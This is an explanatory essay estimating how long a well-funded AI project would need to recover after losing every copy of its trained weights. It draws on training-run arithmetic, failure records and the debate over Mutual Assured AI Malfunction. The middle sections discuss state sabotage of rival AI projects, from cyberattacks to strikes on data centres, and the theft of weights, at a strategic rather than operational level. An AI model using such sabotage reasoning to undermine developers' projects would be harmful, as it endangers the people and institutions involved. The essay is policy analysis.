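# How long losing its trained model weights would delay a well-resourced AI project

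## What is lost when a model's weights are destroyed

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a fairly short program and up to several trillion of these numbers, and it cannot run without them. Finding them takes a long computation on expensive chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

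The question is how long a well-funded AI project, perhaps one backed by a state, would need to recover if it lost every copy of its weights but kept its chips, code, data and staff. This matters partly because Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals respond to any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI with preventive sabotage. The threat is more effective if the damage would delay the victim for a long time, and it isn't obvious that losing the weights would. Nobody appears to have published an estimate for the loss of weights alone, so the delay has to be estimated by breaking it into parts.

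### How training produces the weights

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units. Each connection between two units has a strength, called a weight. The weights are random at the start of training. The model makes a prediction, a program measures the error, and an algorithm called the optimizer shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This process repeats over a great many batches of data. Engineers don't choose any of the resulting values, and nobody could reproduce them from memory. An engineer can, however, remember a model's architecture (the design of its network), according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND.

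In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, the model learns to predict very large amounts of data, much of it text. For example, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI pretrained Kimi K2, a model with 1 trillion parameters (in practice, weights), on 15.5 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words (Kimi Team, *Kimi K2*, 2025). Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is awkward to use.

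Post-training turns the base model into a useful one. Developers train it further on examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that people prefer or that a program verifies as correct, as in mathematics and coding. For Kimi K2, this included a large effort to generate synthetic examples of tool use. Post-training needs less computation than pretraining but much more human labour, much of it trial and error. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI tried four learning rates side by side in the first stage of post-training a 32-billion-parameter model, because theory gave little guidance on which would work. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. A team repeating the work with the settings on file could skip most of that search.

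So chips, data, code and staff all go into the weights, and training leaves other things behind besides the finished model. The most important is the checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the optimizer's state that the developer saves during the run. *LoopTitan* (2026), a paper on an experimental model design, lists what a checkpoint has to hold if a run is to resume exactly:

- the model's weights
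- the optimizer's state, typically running averages of recent adjustments
- the state of the scheduler, which changes the learning rate over time
- the state of the random-number generator in every parallel process
- the position in the training data

In a test with 16 processes, researchers ran four training steps, saved a checkpoint, and resumed from it for four more. The resulting weights and optimizer state were exactly the same as those from eight uninterrupted steps. That was a tiny run on a small model, but large projects also save checkpoints so they can resume training. If a checkpoint from last week survives, the project loses only a week of computation.

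Training also leaves logs of the run and often generated data, which is text that earlier models wrote to train later ones. Ettinger and colleagues published nearly all such material for Olmo 3, including the data for each stage, the code, the intermediate checkpoints and the logs. Without the checkpoints and finished models, that release is roughly what a well-organised project would still have after losing its weights. It is hard for outsiders to know whether the leading companies keep records this complete, because those companies publish little about how they develop their models.

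Repeating a large training run would probably not reproduce the same weights, because the random starting values and the order in which thousands of chips add numbers may differ. The difference matters little, since the project needs a model as capable as the one it lost, and a different set of weights can provide that.

### A small file with many copies

A large model's weights take up little storage. At 2 bytes per weight, a common format, a model with 1 trillion parameters fills about 2 terabytes, which fits on a single drive. Developers can also store each weight in fewer bits. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 2.8 trillion parameters with weights in a 4-bit format, or half a byte each, which comes to 1.4 terabytes. The files that Moonshot released in July 2026 totalled 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*); the difference presumably comes from scaling factors and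 from parts of the model stored at higher precision. A full checkpoint is bigger, because common optimizers keep one or two further numbers for every weight, but its size is still modest for an organisation that owns a data centre.

A few terabytes of weights are easy for their owner to store, although RAND treats terabytes as large, and they are large for a thief who has to move them out unnoticed. The owner has good reasons to hold many copies, because every group of chips that answers users' requests needs the weights in its memory, and backups cost next to nothing compared with the training run they protect. When a developer publishes the weights (an open-weight model), no one controls the copies any longer, and total loss is close to impossible. In the post that announced Kimi K3's release, Willison counted seven providers already selling access to it through one marketplace, OpenRouter.

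Companies that keep their weights private also tend to keep them for a long time. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of every model in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It calls this a "small and low-cost first step". Keeping old models available to the public costs more, because the expense grows roughly in proportion to the number of models offered. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first Anthropic model to go through the full retirement process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

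The promise does not cover a model still in training. That model probably also has the fewest copies, since nobody is serving it to users yet, and it may matter most to a project racing to develop a new ability.

Total loss means that every copy of the project's weights is gone, including backups, checkpoints and deployed copies. This is an extreme assumption, but it isolates the delay caused by losing the weights when nothing else is lost. Most milder losses would cause little delay. A connection of 10 gigabits a second moves 2 terabytes in under half an hour, so a project with one good copy left could be running again within hours or days, depending on how long it took to check and load the copy. In the intermediate cases, only an older checkpoint or an older model survives.

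### How loss differs from theft and from losing the chips

Most writing about protecting weights concerns theft. RAND's study covers the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, but not their availability to the owner. It concentrates on weights because they combine everything expensive about an advanced model: the computation (a reported $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra), the training data and the improvements in method. A thief who has the weights needs only the architecture and enough computing power to run the model. Sella Nevo, who led the study, said in the podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that a theft might put the attacker years ahead of where they would otherwise have been.

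That figure for the thief's gain is large because the thief may lack the chips, data and skill, so it doesn't imply that destroying the weights would set the owner back by years. The owner has all of these and, after a loss, needs only what a second run consumes, mainly chip time and staff attention. RAND notes that anyone with all the prerequisites can reproduce the weights. Theft also leaves the owner with a model and able to continue its research the next day, though with a new competitor, while destruction removes the owner's model without giving one to a rival.

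If someone tampers with the weights, the copies still exist but the owner can't trust them. If no clean copy exists, this amounts to losing the weights.

A project that loses its chips but keeps its weights, a 2-terabyte file, can't run the model or train a new one until it rents or buys replacement chips. If it loses only the weights, it can still train another model. It may even have extra chips for the job, because those that were answering users' requests no longer have a model to run, though not all of them will suit a training run. If it loses both chips and weights, retraining has to wait for new hardware, and the two delays partly add up.

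### Time to parity and delay

Recovery time can mean two things. Time to parity is the time from the loss until the project again has a model as capable as the one it lost. Delay is how far the project is behind its no-loss schedule at some later date. Delay can be much shorter than time to parity.

Suppose, with invented durations, that a project loses its current model, A, on 1 July. It had planned to start training a better model, B, from scratch on 1 August and finish on 1 December. Repeating A would take three months on the same chips. If the project repeats A first, it has A back on 1 October, starts B that day and finishes on 1 February. Its time to parity is three months and its delay is two months. If it instead skips A and trains B as planned, it has nothing as good as A until some point in B's training, so its time to parity may be close to five months. B still finishes on 1 December,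 so the delay is zero.

The better choice depends on the project's purpose. A company with paying customers might want A back quickly, since five months without a product could ruin it. A state project that wants an ability A never had would probably skip rebuilding A.

The example makes two assumptions that shorten the delay. The first is that the loss comes just before a new run begins. If it came on 1 October, B would be two months into training, total loss would destroy its checkpoints too, and B would finish two months late. The second is that B starts from random weights and makes no use of A. In practice, new models often start from a predecessor. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by training the base version of Kimi K2 on a further 15 trillion tokens. If Moonshot had lost that base model just before the new run, and no copies existed elsewhere, following the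 same route would have meant first repeating the original 15.5 trillion tokens of training, roughly doubling the training needed to produce the next model.

### What may survive

Everything so far assumes that the project keeps whatever isn't a weight. In practice some of it might go too, and some weights might escape. The length of the recovery turns mostly on which of the following remain:

- Older models. Strictly, total loss takes these as well. If one survives in an archive, the project can train it further, or use it to write code and generate data.
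- The code and the rest of the recipe, meaning the settings, the data mixture and the order of the steps. A recipe is not tied to one set of weights: Ettinger and colleagues worked theirs out on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer and then applied it quickly to the one with 32 billion.
- The data. A project can collect web text again, if slowly. Data that a lost model generated is harder to replace, because its source is gone.
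- The staff, who hold a good deal of tacit knowledge, skill from practice that they have never written down.
- The lost model's outputs. Saved answers can serve as training material for a new model, a technique known as distillation.
- Other developers' models. These are outside the project's control, and an attack on the project would not normally touch them. A project that needed some working model at once, and could put up with a weaker one, could download Kimi K3 the same day.

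## Three views of how much the loss would matter

Writers on the theft or sabotage of AI models disagree about how much harm an attack could do, and their arguments support three views of how serious losing the weights would be. On the first, the loss would come close to losing the project itself, because the weights are the product of all its money and work. On the second, the loss would only delay a project that can train again. Defenders of MAIM add a third view, that even a short delay could decide which state gains the advantage if it came at the right moment. These writers discuss theft or sabotage in general, so each argument needs some adapting to apply to the loss of weights alone.

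### The MAIM proposal

MAIM is a plan for dealing with superintelligence, which Hendrycks and colleagues define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that if only one state had such a system, it might quickly develop weapons its rivals couldn't match, and might even undermine nuclear deterrence. Its rivals would have little reason to trust a promise of restraint, so they would threaten sabotage.

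Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder that runs from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then physical strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. The lower steps serve partly as warnings. The clearest trigger they propose is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research and development without human involvement and so design their own successors.

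The name echoes the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, however, states threaten to stop a project before it finishes, whereas in nuclear deterrence they threaten to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme. They hope it will delay dangerous projects for some years, rather than prevent them outright, until states can agree on something more stable.

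Their reasons for expecting sabotage to work mostly concern equipment. Leading AI development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that a state couldn't easily put them underground, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They also think that most AI companies have very lax security. Delaney's review of the debate, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, likewise summarises the threat as cyberattacks on data centres and strikes on computing and energy infrastructure. A project that lost only its weights would suffer less damage than the targets in most of these scenarios.

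### The weights as the project's whole value

One view is that losing the weights would be a disaster because producing them takes so much computation and data. For GPT-4, RAND cites an estimated several thousand GPU-years of computation (a GPU-year is one AI chip running for a year) and a rumoured 10 terabytes or more of training data. Using the finished model cost very little by comparison, an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens.

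Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, puts the point more dramatically in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He writes that an adversary could match the owner's trillions of dollars, best minds and decades of work just by stealing the file of model weights. He compares this to the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos.

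If we apply this reasoning to destruction, the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The weights of a leading model result from spending on chips, data and research that very few organisations can afford.
2. Without the weights, none of that spending gives the owner a working model.
3. Destroying every copy therefore destroys what the spending bought.
4. So the loss sets the owner back by something like the whole of the original effort.

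Neither RAND nor Aschenbrenner draws that conclusion, and their premises don't support it, because (3) is true only of the model itself and (4) is true only if the inputs are lost too.

The owner still has the inputs, so it mainly needs chip time for a second run. As an illustration, if the first run took 5,000 GPU-years, an owner with 20,000 suitable chips could repeat the computation in three months. A very expensive run can therefore be fairly quick to repeat for an owner that already has the equipment.

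Aschenbrenner's other claims support the same conclusion. He says that stealing GPT-4's weights without the underlying recipe wouldn't do much for China, and that protecting algorithmic secrets, the key technical breakthroughs, is arguably more important for now than protecting weights. He estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by roughly a factor of three each year. If American companies kept their secrets, he expects their advantage to be equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much computing power. An owner that loses only its weights keeps that entire advantage. Even the atomic bomb comparison applies differently when weights are destroyed rather than stolen, because a wartime United States that had lost its finished bombs would still have had the plants that made the uranium and plutonium for them.

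Theft is also permanent in a way that destruction isn't, because the owner of a leaked model can never take it back. RAND counts at least one case in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked.

The case for treating the loss as a disaster is much stronger if the model does AI research itself. Aschenbrenner worries most about the theft of an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve their successors very quickly. Such a model would be a large part of the project's workforce, so losing it would remove much of the labour available for rebuilding, and the assumption that the project keeps its staff would be only partly true. How much this matters depends on how much of the work the model did and whether the human staff could still do it.

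### Destruction as delay

Critics of MAIM have argued the opposite. One is David Abecassis, in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to stop the development of smarter-than-human AI for now. He points out that developers track a model's performance closely during pretraining, so they would plausibly notice interference long before the run ended. He says the developer loses some progress at most, because it can restart or go back to the last good version.

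Abecassis expects attacks on hardware to have trouble reaching all of a project's chips. A large project may use several types of chip in facilities run by different organisations, and an operator who notices an attack can turn off the power. Physical weapons also have trouble reaching everything. In tabletop exercises about a race to superintelligence, Abecassis has often seen the American and Chinese players sabotage each other's projects, after which both sides carried on more slowly. He hadn't yet seen a game in which sabotage halted AI development, even with physical strikes, though he admits the sample is small. The games also depend on what the players and organisers believe about recovery, so they are better evidence of informed opinion than of how long a real project would take to recover.

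Wildeford and Delaney reach a similar conclusion in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. They argue that a state can rebuild a destroyed data centre and a developer can move its training to another site. As training becomes easier to spread over many locations, they expect strikes on any one of them to do less damage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) goes further, arguing that with enough progress in algorithms, hardware and distributed training, developers will eventually be able to build models beyond the frontier without big data centres.

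On this view, sabotage can only delay a model, because no realistic attack destroys all of the people, knowledge and equipment needed to build one, and a determined state will use whatever remains to try again.

Losing only the weights strengthens part of this case, because the project doesn't have to rebuild a data centre or move its training. But total loss leaves no checkpoint to go back to, which weakens another part. The project has to restart, which could delay it by months, whereas going back to a checkpoint might have delayed it by days.

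None of these critics says how long a delay they mean by "only delay", which could describe three weeks or three years. Their examples range from reverting to an earlier checkpoint to building a new data centre, so they don't show that these critics agree recovery is quick.

A more serious difficulty is that an attacker might strike again. Suppose a training run takes four months and the project loses everything at the end of each of its first three attempts. The fourth attempt then finishes a year late, even though each loss added only four months. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats the viability of repeated sabotage as an open research question. The project would presumably improve its security and keep better-protected backups after the first loss, so a second successful attack should be harder, but it's difficult to say how much harder.

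Continual low-level sabotage of the kind in Abecassis's games would put a project further behind for as long as the sabotage lasted. A project working at 80% of its normal speed, for example, needs 15 months to do a year's work. A single loss of weights delays a project once, after which it can return to its normal speed.

### Why a short delay might be enough

Defenders of MAIM can accept nearly all of this. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves describe the result of mutual sabotage as a stalemate that postpones superintelligence. They part from the critics on how much a postponement could be worth, and their reasoning depends on AI taking over AI research:

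1. At some point AI systems will do AI research by themselves and greatly speed it up.
2. While that lasts, a lead of a few months will amount to years of progress at the old rate.
3. A state with a large enough lead in capability could dominate its rivals.
4. So costing the leading project a few months at that stage could stop one state from dominating the others.

Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the first premise with a tenfold speed-up, which would fit a decade of AI progress into a year. At that rate, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace.

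Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a large gap will open. They describe progress from 2022 to 2025 as fairly digestible, with China only about six months behind the United States, and note that capabilities may not jump suddenly. A commenter on their article, defending the proposal, replies that the gap in capability is what matters to a rival. If both sides were confident of staying close throughout, they would have less reason to sabotage each other. But if progress accelerates, a small gap in time may become a large gap in capability.

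Hendrycks and Khoja make the same argument at more length. They quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on the prospect of doing a decade's worth of research in a year or a month, and they say that states can't base their security on the hope that the AI companies are wrong about automated research. That is a good reason for a state to take the possibility seriously, but it isn't much evidence that the speed-up will happen or be as large as tenfold. The case for (4) weakens a lot if the speed-up is closer to twofold.

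If the speed-up does happen, a project that needs three months to retrain would still be about three months late, but each month would matter more. A rival that starts its own recursion during those three months could make progress that would have taken two and a half years at the old rate. The victim, meanwhile, might have to retrain at closer to human speed, because it would have lost the AI systems that had been doing its research. In this case, the worry about losing an automated workforce and the worry about short delays reinforce each other.

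The timing has to be right, though. Abecassis notes that some people think a recursion could go too quickly for a rival to spot it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the gap between recursion and superintelligence at months to years, which would leave time to act. If it takes only a couple of weeks, an attack would probably come too late. A loss well before the recursion begins would also matter less, because the project would lose months of ordinary progress and might recover before the fast period.

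The third premise is also open to dispute. Wildeford and Delaney think that states could probably protect their nuclear forces well enough to keep a deterrent even against a rival with superintelligence. If so, a lead of a few months might bring large advantages but not domination, and a delay of a few months would matter less.

An attacker with no hope of overtaking the leader could still benefit from a delay by using the time to negotiate or build up its defences. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM would be worthwhile even against a state determined to race, partly because that state would have to spend resources on protecting its project that could have gone into research.

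### Where the views part

The second and third views are compatible, because someone can believe that a project would recover within months and that those months might be decisive. The disagreement over the length of the delay is between people who see the weights as most of what a project has and people who think it could produce them again.

Which view is right depends first on how fast the project can repeat the training run. A three-month rerun on chips it already owns would support the critics of MAIM, but their case would be weaker if large runs often fail or if the chips are busy with work the project can't interrupt. It also depends on how much of the code, the data, the staff and the old model's saved outputs the project still has.

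How much each model depends on the previous one could matter even more. A developer that has spent two years training each model on top of its predecessor may have to redo several runs or find a faster way to produce an equivalent model.

How much the lost time matters then depends on how close the rivals are. If the victim led by six months, roughly the lead Wildeford and Delaney give the United States, a three-month delay would leave it ahead and a nine-month delay would put it behind. If it led by two years, it would stay ahead after either delay.

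It's less clear how much a delay would matter to a state. Abecassis doubts that the prospect of a mere delay would deter a state that thinks world dominance is within reach, while Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that a state would press on whatever the consequences once it expected a strong response. A better estimate of the retraining time wouldn't settle the disagreement, which is partly about how much risk governments would accept.

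## How long a training run takes to repeat, and how often it fails

After a total loss, the project has to do the whole training computation again. If nothing goes wrong, the time this takes is the amount of computation divided by the cluster's speed. But on a large cluster some component fails every few hours, bugs can corrupt the calculation without anyone noticing, and some runs end with a model that isn't good enough. Most of these problems cause delays of hours or days, and a project repeating a run that already worked should avoid many of the worst ones.

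### From computation to calendar time

Developers measure training computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. The running time is:

time = training FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × uptime)

Peak speed is the most FLOP per second a chip can perform. Utilisation is the share of that speed a run achieves while it is working. It is usually well below 100%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Uptime is the share of calendar time in which the run makes new progress, rather than restarting or repeating lost work.

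Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024, is a good test of the formula because Meta published most of the inputs in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta trained the model's 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens. The common rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token gives a total of about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches Meta's own figure. The run used up to 16,384 H100s, an Nvidia chip with a peak speed of about 989 trillion FLOP per second at the precision Meta chose. Each chip ran at about 400 trillion FLOP per second, roughly 40% of the peak. At that speed the computation takes 67 days. Meta reports uptime of more than 90%, so 75 days is a reasonable estimate of the calendar time.

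*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the length of the same run as 54 days. That looks like a misreading, since Meta calls the 54 days a snapshot of the run, and 54 days at full speed would cover only about 80% of the computation.

For a larger case, suppose a model needs 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, about 13 times as much as Llama 3.1 405B, and the project has 200,000 H100s running at 35% utilisation.

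| | Llama 3.1 405B | Larger run (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Training FLOP | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Chips | 16,384 H100s | 200,000 H100s |
| Achieved speed per chip | 400 trillion FLOP/s | 346 trillion FLOP/s |
| Days with no downtime | 67 | 84 |
| Days at 90% uptime | 75 | 93 |
| Days at 90% uptime with half the chips | 149 | 186 |

The larger run takes only slightly longer because the number of chips has grown almost as much as the computation.

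The number of chips in the example is plausible. Josh You, an analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. It is less clear whether a project would devote that many chips to one run. Josh You said it would be "pretty irresponsible" for OpenAI to tie up around half its GPUs for three months, because the company also needs them to answer users and run experiments. A project that has just lost its model has an unusually good reason to commit that many, and some of its chips would otherwise sit idle. But if it could spare only 100,000, the run would take six months instead of three.

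### Why more chips help only up to a point

According to the formula, two million chips would finish the larger run in just over eight days. This wouldn't work in practice, because each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. The project can divide the batch of text for one step among many chips, but it has to finish that step before starting the next.

Meta's schedule for Llama 3.1 405B covered 1.2 million steps, so each took about five seconds. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a pair of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a larger model trained on 33 trillion tokens in batches of up to 94.4 million, which implies at least 350,000 steps. To finish them in eight days, a project would need to complete a step every two seconds. If it split a batch of that size among two million chips, each would have only about 47 tokens' worth of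 work per step before exchanging results with the others, so the chips would spend most of their time communicating.

Larger batches help somewhat, since they mean fewer steps and more work per chip. However, each batch is used to estimate which direction to move the weights, and once that estimate is good, adding more text uses computation without improving the step much. Very large batches can also make training unstable early on, so Meta started with batches of 4 million tokens and later increased them to 16 million.

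Communication between chips reduces the gains well before this limit. When Meta went from 8,192 chips to 16,384 and kept the batch size the same, the speed of each chip fell from 430 trillion to 400 trillion FLOP per second, so doubling the chips made training 1.86 times as fast. A single slow chip can also hold up thousands of others waiting for its results. A project that had acquired more chips since its first run could still expect to finish the second one sooner, but the speedup would be smaller than the increase in chips.

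Reinforcement learning adds time that the formula largely leaves out. Each round normally has to wait until the model has finished its attempts at a set of tasks. The model writes each attempt one token at a time, so a long attempt takes a long time however many chips the project owns. Tools add further delay, because the model has to wait for operations such as software tests to finish. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) compares training on mathematics and software engineering using 128 GPUs, and reports that software engineering took longer because tool use greatly lengthened the attempts.

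A hypothetical training run of 1,000 one-hour rounds would take about 42 days. If each round lasts as long as its slowest attempt, doubling the chips allows more attempts per round but doesn't shorten the run. Developers can save some time by starting the next round before the slowest attempts have finished, but the model then learns partly from attempts generated by an older version of itself.

Post-training used to be a minor part of training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5, its largest model when it came out in February 2025, and only about $2 million on post-training. But from about September 2024, new methods let developers put much more computation into reinforcement learning and reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. For a model made this way, the 93 days in the example may leave out much of the work.

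### How long recent runs took

Leading companies rarely publish the length of their training runs, so the best evidence on frontier models is a trend. Epoch AI found that estimated training time grew about 1.4-fold a year (90% confidence interval 1.3 to 1.5) across 38 large language models released since 2020, each among the five largest of its time. If we start from 75 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, that trend implies about five months for a comparable leading model in 2026. This is a rough extrapolation from one model, and a developer that buys enough chips can go faster.

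Epoch AI doesn't expect training runs to get longer indefinitely. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so beyond some length a developer does better to start later than to extend a run on older equipment. Epoch AI estimates that length at about nine months (range 6 to 14) and expects leading developers to reach it around 2027 (range 2025 to 2029). Few developers are therefore likely to choose a pretraining run much longer than nine months, making that a rough ceiling on the time needed to repeat one on the same chips.

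The individual figures that developers do publish mostly concern smaller models:

- Wan and colleagues describe two ByteDance pretraining runs on 9,600 GPUs. One took three months and produced a conventional model with more than 70 billion parameters. The other took one month, for a model with more than 200 billion parameters that uses only some of them for each token.
- *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) gives 36 and 49 days for two models from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, and estimates about 215 days for one with 40 billion.
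- DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million GPU-hours, a figure that *DeepResearchEval* (2026) quotes from DeepSeek's own paper. On 2,000 GPUs that would be 58 days.

Leaked data suggests GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train on about 25,000 older Nvidia chips, according to Transformer. Training time evidently depends less on the size of the model than on the size of the cluster, since Salamandra's 40-billion-parameter model took seven months while ByteDance trained a model at least five times as large in one month.

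Release dates don't help much in estimating how long a training run took. As Epoch AI notes, weeks or months often pass between the end of training and the announcement.

### How often the hardware interrupts a run

All the chips in a large run normally have to finish a step before any of them can begin the next. If one fails, the run usually stops, loads the latest checkpoint and repeats the work done since then. A new run started after a total loss of the weights can recover from failures in the same way, because it saves its own checkpoints.

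During a 54-day period of Llama 3 training, Meta counted 466 interruptions. It had planned 47 of them, for reasons such as firmware upgrades and changes to the data. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Meta attributed 78% of these to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, with GPU problems alone accounting for 59%. Another 54 came from software bugs. Staff had to do significant manual work only three times, because automated systems handled the other interruptions.

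Records this detailed are unusual. *Salamandra Technical Report* mentions that a few developers have released complete logbooks of their daily problems. The best-known is Meta's, for OPT-175B, a 2022 model.

Each interruption delays training by the time needed to restart plus the time needed to redo the work done since the last checkpoint. If a restart takes ten minutes and the project saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, each failure loses an average of 25 minutes, 15 of them from lost work. With a failure every three hours, the project loses about 14% of its time. It can reduce this by saving more often, as long as saving doesn't pause training, and by keeping spare machines ready.

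ByteDance's ByteRobust system saves a checkpoint at every step with less than 1% overhead, and keeps a few machines that have already passed their checks on standby. Wan and colleagues report uptime of up to 97% in two runs on 9,600 GPUs. The three-month run had 175 incidents, and the one-month run had 125.

Larger clusters fail more often. At Llama 3's failure rate per chip, the run on 200,000 H100s would be interrupted unexpectedly every 15 minutes. If each interruption set the run back 25 minutes, it would make almost no progress. *SPARe* (2026) reports a similar result from simulations of clusters with more than 100,000 GPUs. In a deliberately harsh setting, a run that relied on checkpoints alone completed only a few steps in the time that more redundant designs needed to finish training. Those designs give several groups of chips the same work so one failure doesn't stop the run, but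 the duplication uses computing power.

The 90% uptime in the larger example therefore requires fast recovery. If the run lost only a minute to each failure, it would lose about 6% of its time. *Leto* (2026) measures recovery times of tens of seconds when a project keeps its checkpoints in memory and has spare machines ready, but on only 64 GPUs. A project that has trained a model on 200,000 chips has presumably solved this problem, and it would still have the software after losing the weights.

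Some faults take longer to diagnose because they produce no error message. Wan and colleagues describe a run that froze and took more than an hour and a half to diagnose by hand. In another case, engineers needed more than eight hours of testing to find a GPU that occasionally gave wrong answers. This type of fault is called silent data corruption. Because the chips combine their results at every step, an error on one machine can affect the entire model. The Nvidia diagnostic tool that ByteDance used caught only 70% of such cases.

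Even these failures delay a run by hours, not months. In a well-run project, hardware failures probably add about 3% to 15% to the running time. The published figures may slightly understate the delay, since developers are more likely to write about successful runs.

### When the training itself goes wrong

A run can also fail while every chip works correctly. Developers track the loss, a measure of the error in the model's predictions, which should fall gradually but sometimes jumps. DeepSeek had notable trouble with these loss spikes when it trained DeepSeek-V4, and going back to an earlier checkpoint stopped them only temporarily.

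DeepSeek-V4 is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that many of its layers contain hundreds of small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. DeepSeek traced the spikes to extreme values in these layers, which the routing seemed to make worse. It found two remedies. One limits how large certain values can become, and the other uses slightly older weights to choose the experts. The system turns the second on for a while after each spike. Training is about 20% slower while it is on, but the overall slowdown was negligible. DeepSeek says it doesn't fully understand why either remedy works.

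Meta had less trouble training Llama 3.1 405B. It had chosen a conventional design over a mixture of experts to keep training stable, and it saw few loss spikes and never had to intervene to correct a divergence.

Bugs in the arithmetic can be worse than spikes, because the model may keep improving, only more slowly than it should. *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs*, a post on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports a rumour that GPT-4's training started badly because OpenAI added up numbers in a 16-bit format. Above 2,048, this format can represent only even numbers, so a running total that increases by 1 each time gets stuck at 2,048. If the correct total were 10,000, the result would be about a fifth of that. The post also reports rumours that mistakes in routing harmed Llama 4 and Gemini 2 Pro. All these accounts are second-hand, although the mechanisms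 they describe are real.

In its summary of OpenAI's podcast on GPT-4.5, Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking training runs, describes a rare bug in a basic addition function that caused silent errors and took a lot of work to find. Part of the difficulty came from the scale of the run. The web page *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying the company couldn't have trained GPT-4.5 on exactly the same software and hardware as GPT-4.

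Small tests don't reliably expose such problems. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes how a group of five organisations trained the model Solar Open on 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs in 2025. Storage became a bottleneck when about 60 machines were running together, although tests on two to four machines hadn't revealed the problem. Patel's source expected new faults to keep appearing at each new scale. If so, they mostly affect developers who are scaling up, because a project repeating a run has already dealt with the faults at that scale.

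A run can also finish without any technical fault and produce a disappointing model. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI charged 15 to 30 times as much for GPT-4.5 as for its predecessor GPT-4o and wasn't sure it would keep offering the model to outside developers. OpenAI at first called GPT-4.5 "not a frontier model" in its technical paper, but deleted the line within hours. You told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, however, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that GPT-4.5 proved scaling could continue.

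Meta had similar trouble with Behemoth, a model with 2 trillion parameters. *8 reasons all is not well in GenAI land* (Buntz, 2025) summarises reports that Meta postponed the model's release from April 2025 to at least the autumn because engineers were struggling to improve it and staff doubted whether it was a big enough advance.

### What a proven recipe changes

A project repeating its own training run already knows that the recipe, at that size and on that data, produced a model worth having. It has no need to repeat a run that produced a disappointing model, so most of the risk of ending up with another Behemoth is gone.

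Repeating a training run also skips most of the experiments that led to it. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) shows that companies use more of their research computing on experiments, generated data and unreleased models than on final runs. According to the summary by Weights & Biases, the work on GPT-4.5 left OpenAI able to retrain GPT-4 with far fewer people and greater stability. A project that has lost its weights would be in a very similar position.

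A repeat may be faster than the original. ByteDance started both of its runs with a basic version of the code and improved it along the way, raising utilisation by factors of 1.25 and 1.58. If utilisation rose steadily, repeats that used the final code from the first day would take about 90% and 82% of the original time, respectively. The actual saving would depend on when the improvements came and whether they suited every stage of training.

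A repeat run would also have fewer stops. Code or data changes and rollbacks to older code made up 18% of the incidents in ByteDance's three-month run and 36% in the one-month run. A team with the finished code could avoid nearly all of these, but this would save little time, because a typical code or data change took about a minute to apply.

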